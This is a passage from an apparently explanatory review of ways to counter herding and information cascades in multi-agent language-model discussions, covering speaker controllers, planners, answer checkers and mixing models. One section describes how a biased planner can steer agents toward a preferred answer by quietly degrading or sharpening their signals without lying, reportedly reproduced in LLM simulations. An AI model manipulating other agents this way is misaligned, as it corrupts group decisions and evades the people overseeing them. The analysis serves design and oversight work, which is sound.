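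The HiddenBench comparison may not use the same tasks throughout. The controller's accuracies are all multiples of 1/45, which suggests it ran on only 45 of the benchmark's 65 tasks, while Babu and colleagues took the fixed-rotation figures from the earlier baseline. Even if the controller would have failed the other 20 tasks, its accuracy across all 65 would be about 57%, so task selection alone can't explain the improvement.

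Most of the benefit seems to come from drawing out missing facts. Accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the request to a quiet agent, and removing the request for new facts also lowered it substantially. Removing the challenge had only a modest effect. The researchers didn't compare the controller with a simpler method, which matters because Li and colleagues achieved a similar improvement just by making every agent disclose its facts in the first round. The controller may be worth using only when agents have too many facts to share them all.

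The system needs considerable extra computation because, before each turn, it tries all four requests in separate copies of the discussion and keeps one. With four agents, this takes at least four messages and 16 reports of beliefs, while a fixed rotation needs one message. The system also has a limited statistical guarantee. At a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time, the controller's proposal falls short of the best of the four requests by no more than a threshold set in earlier trials. The comparison uses the controller's own measure of progress, so the guarantee doesn't cover whether the group reaches the right answer.

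### A planner that delays or steers the cascade

A planner can also delay a cascade by asking agents to keep reporting their own signals even once it would be rational to follow the others. *Interacting Large Language Model Agents. Bayesian Social Learning Based Interpretable Models* (Jain and Krishnamurthy, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the best policy is for agents to report their private observations until the public evidence for an answer reaches a threshold, and then choose the answer it favours.

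The basic cascade model with q = 0.7 shows what a higher threshold gains and costs:

| Lead at which agents start to follow | Public probability at that point | Chance that the cascade is wrong | Average number of agents that report first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 84% | 16% | 3.4 |
| 3 | 93% | 7% | 6.4 |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 12.1 |

If agents stop reporting at a lead of two, they stop when they would have anyway. If they continue past that point, an agent whose signal opposes the lead has to post an answer it should consider probably wrong. Independent agents may refuse, so Jain and Krishnamurthy also analysed payments for revealing a signal, which have to grow as the public evidence becomes stronger. Reporting private observations also reduces privacy, which matters if they contain medical records or a company's data. The numerical tests of these policies assumed observations that were right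 70% of the time, so they don't show how reliably language models would follow such a policy.

A planner with more resources can improve the agents' signals instead. In the model of *Steering the Herd*, a planner chooses how reliable each agent's signal is, and larger changes use more resources. If one answer is 84% likely given the public evidence and the planner raises the reliability of the next agent's signal from 70% to 90%, the agent follows its signal instead of the crowd. It then errs 10% of the time instead of 16%, and its choice gives later agents new information. A good time to improve an agent's signal is therefore just after a cascade has begun.

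The same power is dangerous if the planner wants a particular outcome. Suppose it wants agents to choose A, and the public evidence gives A a 65% chance of being correct. An agent whose private signal is 70% reliable follows that signal, and so chooses A with a probability of 56%. If the planner reduces the signal's reliability to 60%, the public evidence outweighs the signal and the agent always chooses A. Later agents learn nothing from that choice, so the public evidence stays the same and the planner can keep every one of them choosing A. There is a 35% chance that A is wrong, and the group would never find out.

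If the crowd leans against A, the biased planner has the opposite incentive, to make signals more reliable. When the public evidence gives A a 25% chance of being right, an agent whose signal is 70% reliable always chooses B. Raising the reliability to 80% creates a 35% chance that the agent will choose A and move the public evidence in its favour. The planner never lies in either case, and every agent knows how reliable its signal is. Telling agents how reliable their signals are is therefore not enough protection, and a system with a central planner also needs someone to check when the planner improves signals and when it degrades them. In simulations where language models played both planner and agents, the planner's behaviour broadly followed these predictions.

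### Checking answers before they spread

A separate checker could stop a wrong claim before other agents build on it, but only if the checker can recognise the error. Kaesberg tested a weak form of this check by asking individual agents whether they accepted the group's final answer. On three of the four datasets, agents challenged about 20% of answers when they saw only the answer, and about 10% when they also saw the discussion. On the fourth, StrategyQA, the rate fell from about 70% to about 10%. The discussion may have helped agents understand a correct answer, but it also exposed them to the reasoning that had persuaded the group.

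On average, the challenges changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. When Kaesberg supplied deliberately wrong answers written by another model, agents challenged almost all of them on tasks that required finding information in a text, but only about 60% on the multiple-choice exam questions.

False alarms limit what such a checker can achieve. Suppose a group is right 84% of the time, and the checker objects to 60% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones. Out of 100 answers, the checker will object to about 26, of which 17 were right. If the group adopts the checker's own answer after each objection, the check could easily introduce more errors than it corrects. It is safer for an objection to trigger a test that brings in new evidence, such as running the code or opening the cited document. Checking every message would also take much more computation and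 time, so a system might check only claims that many later steps depend on.

### Mixing models

Different models can catch mistakes that copies of one model share. Kaesberg describes earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which discussions between different models beat the baseline by a larger margin as the models became more varied. Babu and colleagues report that their controller still worked when each agent ran on a different model, although groups of weak models were still limited by how well they could extract evidence.

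The usual drawback of mixing models is that some are less accurate than the best one. Suppose three copies of a model are each right 80% of the time, share one signal on half of all questions, and err independently on the rest. Their majority vote is right about 85% of the time. Three different models that are each right 75% of the time, with independent errors, do almost as well, at 84%. If the copies share a signal on three quarters of the questions, their accuracy falls to 82% and the mixed group is better. Since different models also share some errors, a designer should measure how often the candidate models fail together before replacing a strong model with a weaker one.

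Mixing different models in a group doesn't stop them from following each other. If one model answers first and the others defer to it, the group may repeat that model's errors as much as a group of its copies would. Mixing therefore helps most when the members answer before they see each other's choices.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | Cause it addresses | What it leaves in place | Main cost |
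|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to stand firm | Excess weight on others' choices | Common errors and double counting | Agents also reject peers who are right |
| Reasoning or tools that check the answer | Excess weight, where the check succeeds | Errors that also affect the check | More computation, and little benefit on questions of recall |
| Blind first votes | Order of speaking and excess weight | Common errors | Agents can't combine their private facts before voting |
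| Sharing facts instead of verdicts | Loss of private evidence, including through early speakers | Common errors, and double counting unless the system records origins | Longer prompts and less privacy |
| Recording the origin of reports | Double counting | Blind spots of a shared model | Verified records and an estimate of how errors correlate |
| Controlling who speaks | Order of speaking and unshared facts | Common errors | Many additional model calls |
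| Delaying the cascade | Order of speaking | Common errors | Some agents must post answers they consider wrong |
| Improving signals through a planner | Weak private evidence in a cascade | Errors or bias in the planner | Better evidence costs money, and someone must oversee the planner |
| Checking answers | Common errors, if the checker has independent evidence | Errors that the checker shares | False alarms and delay |
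| Mixing models | Common errors | Excess weight and order of speaking | Some members may be less accurate |
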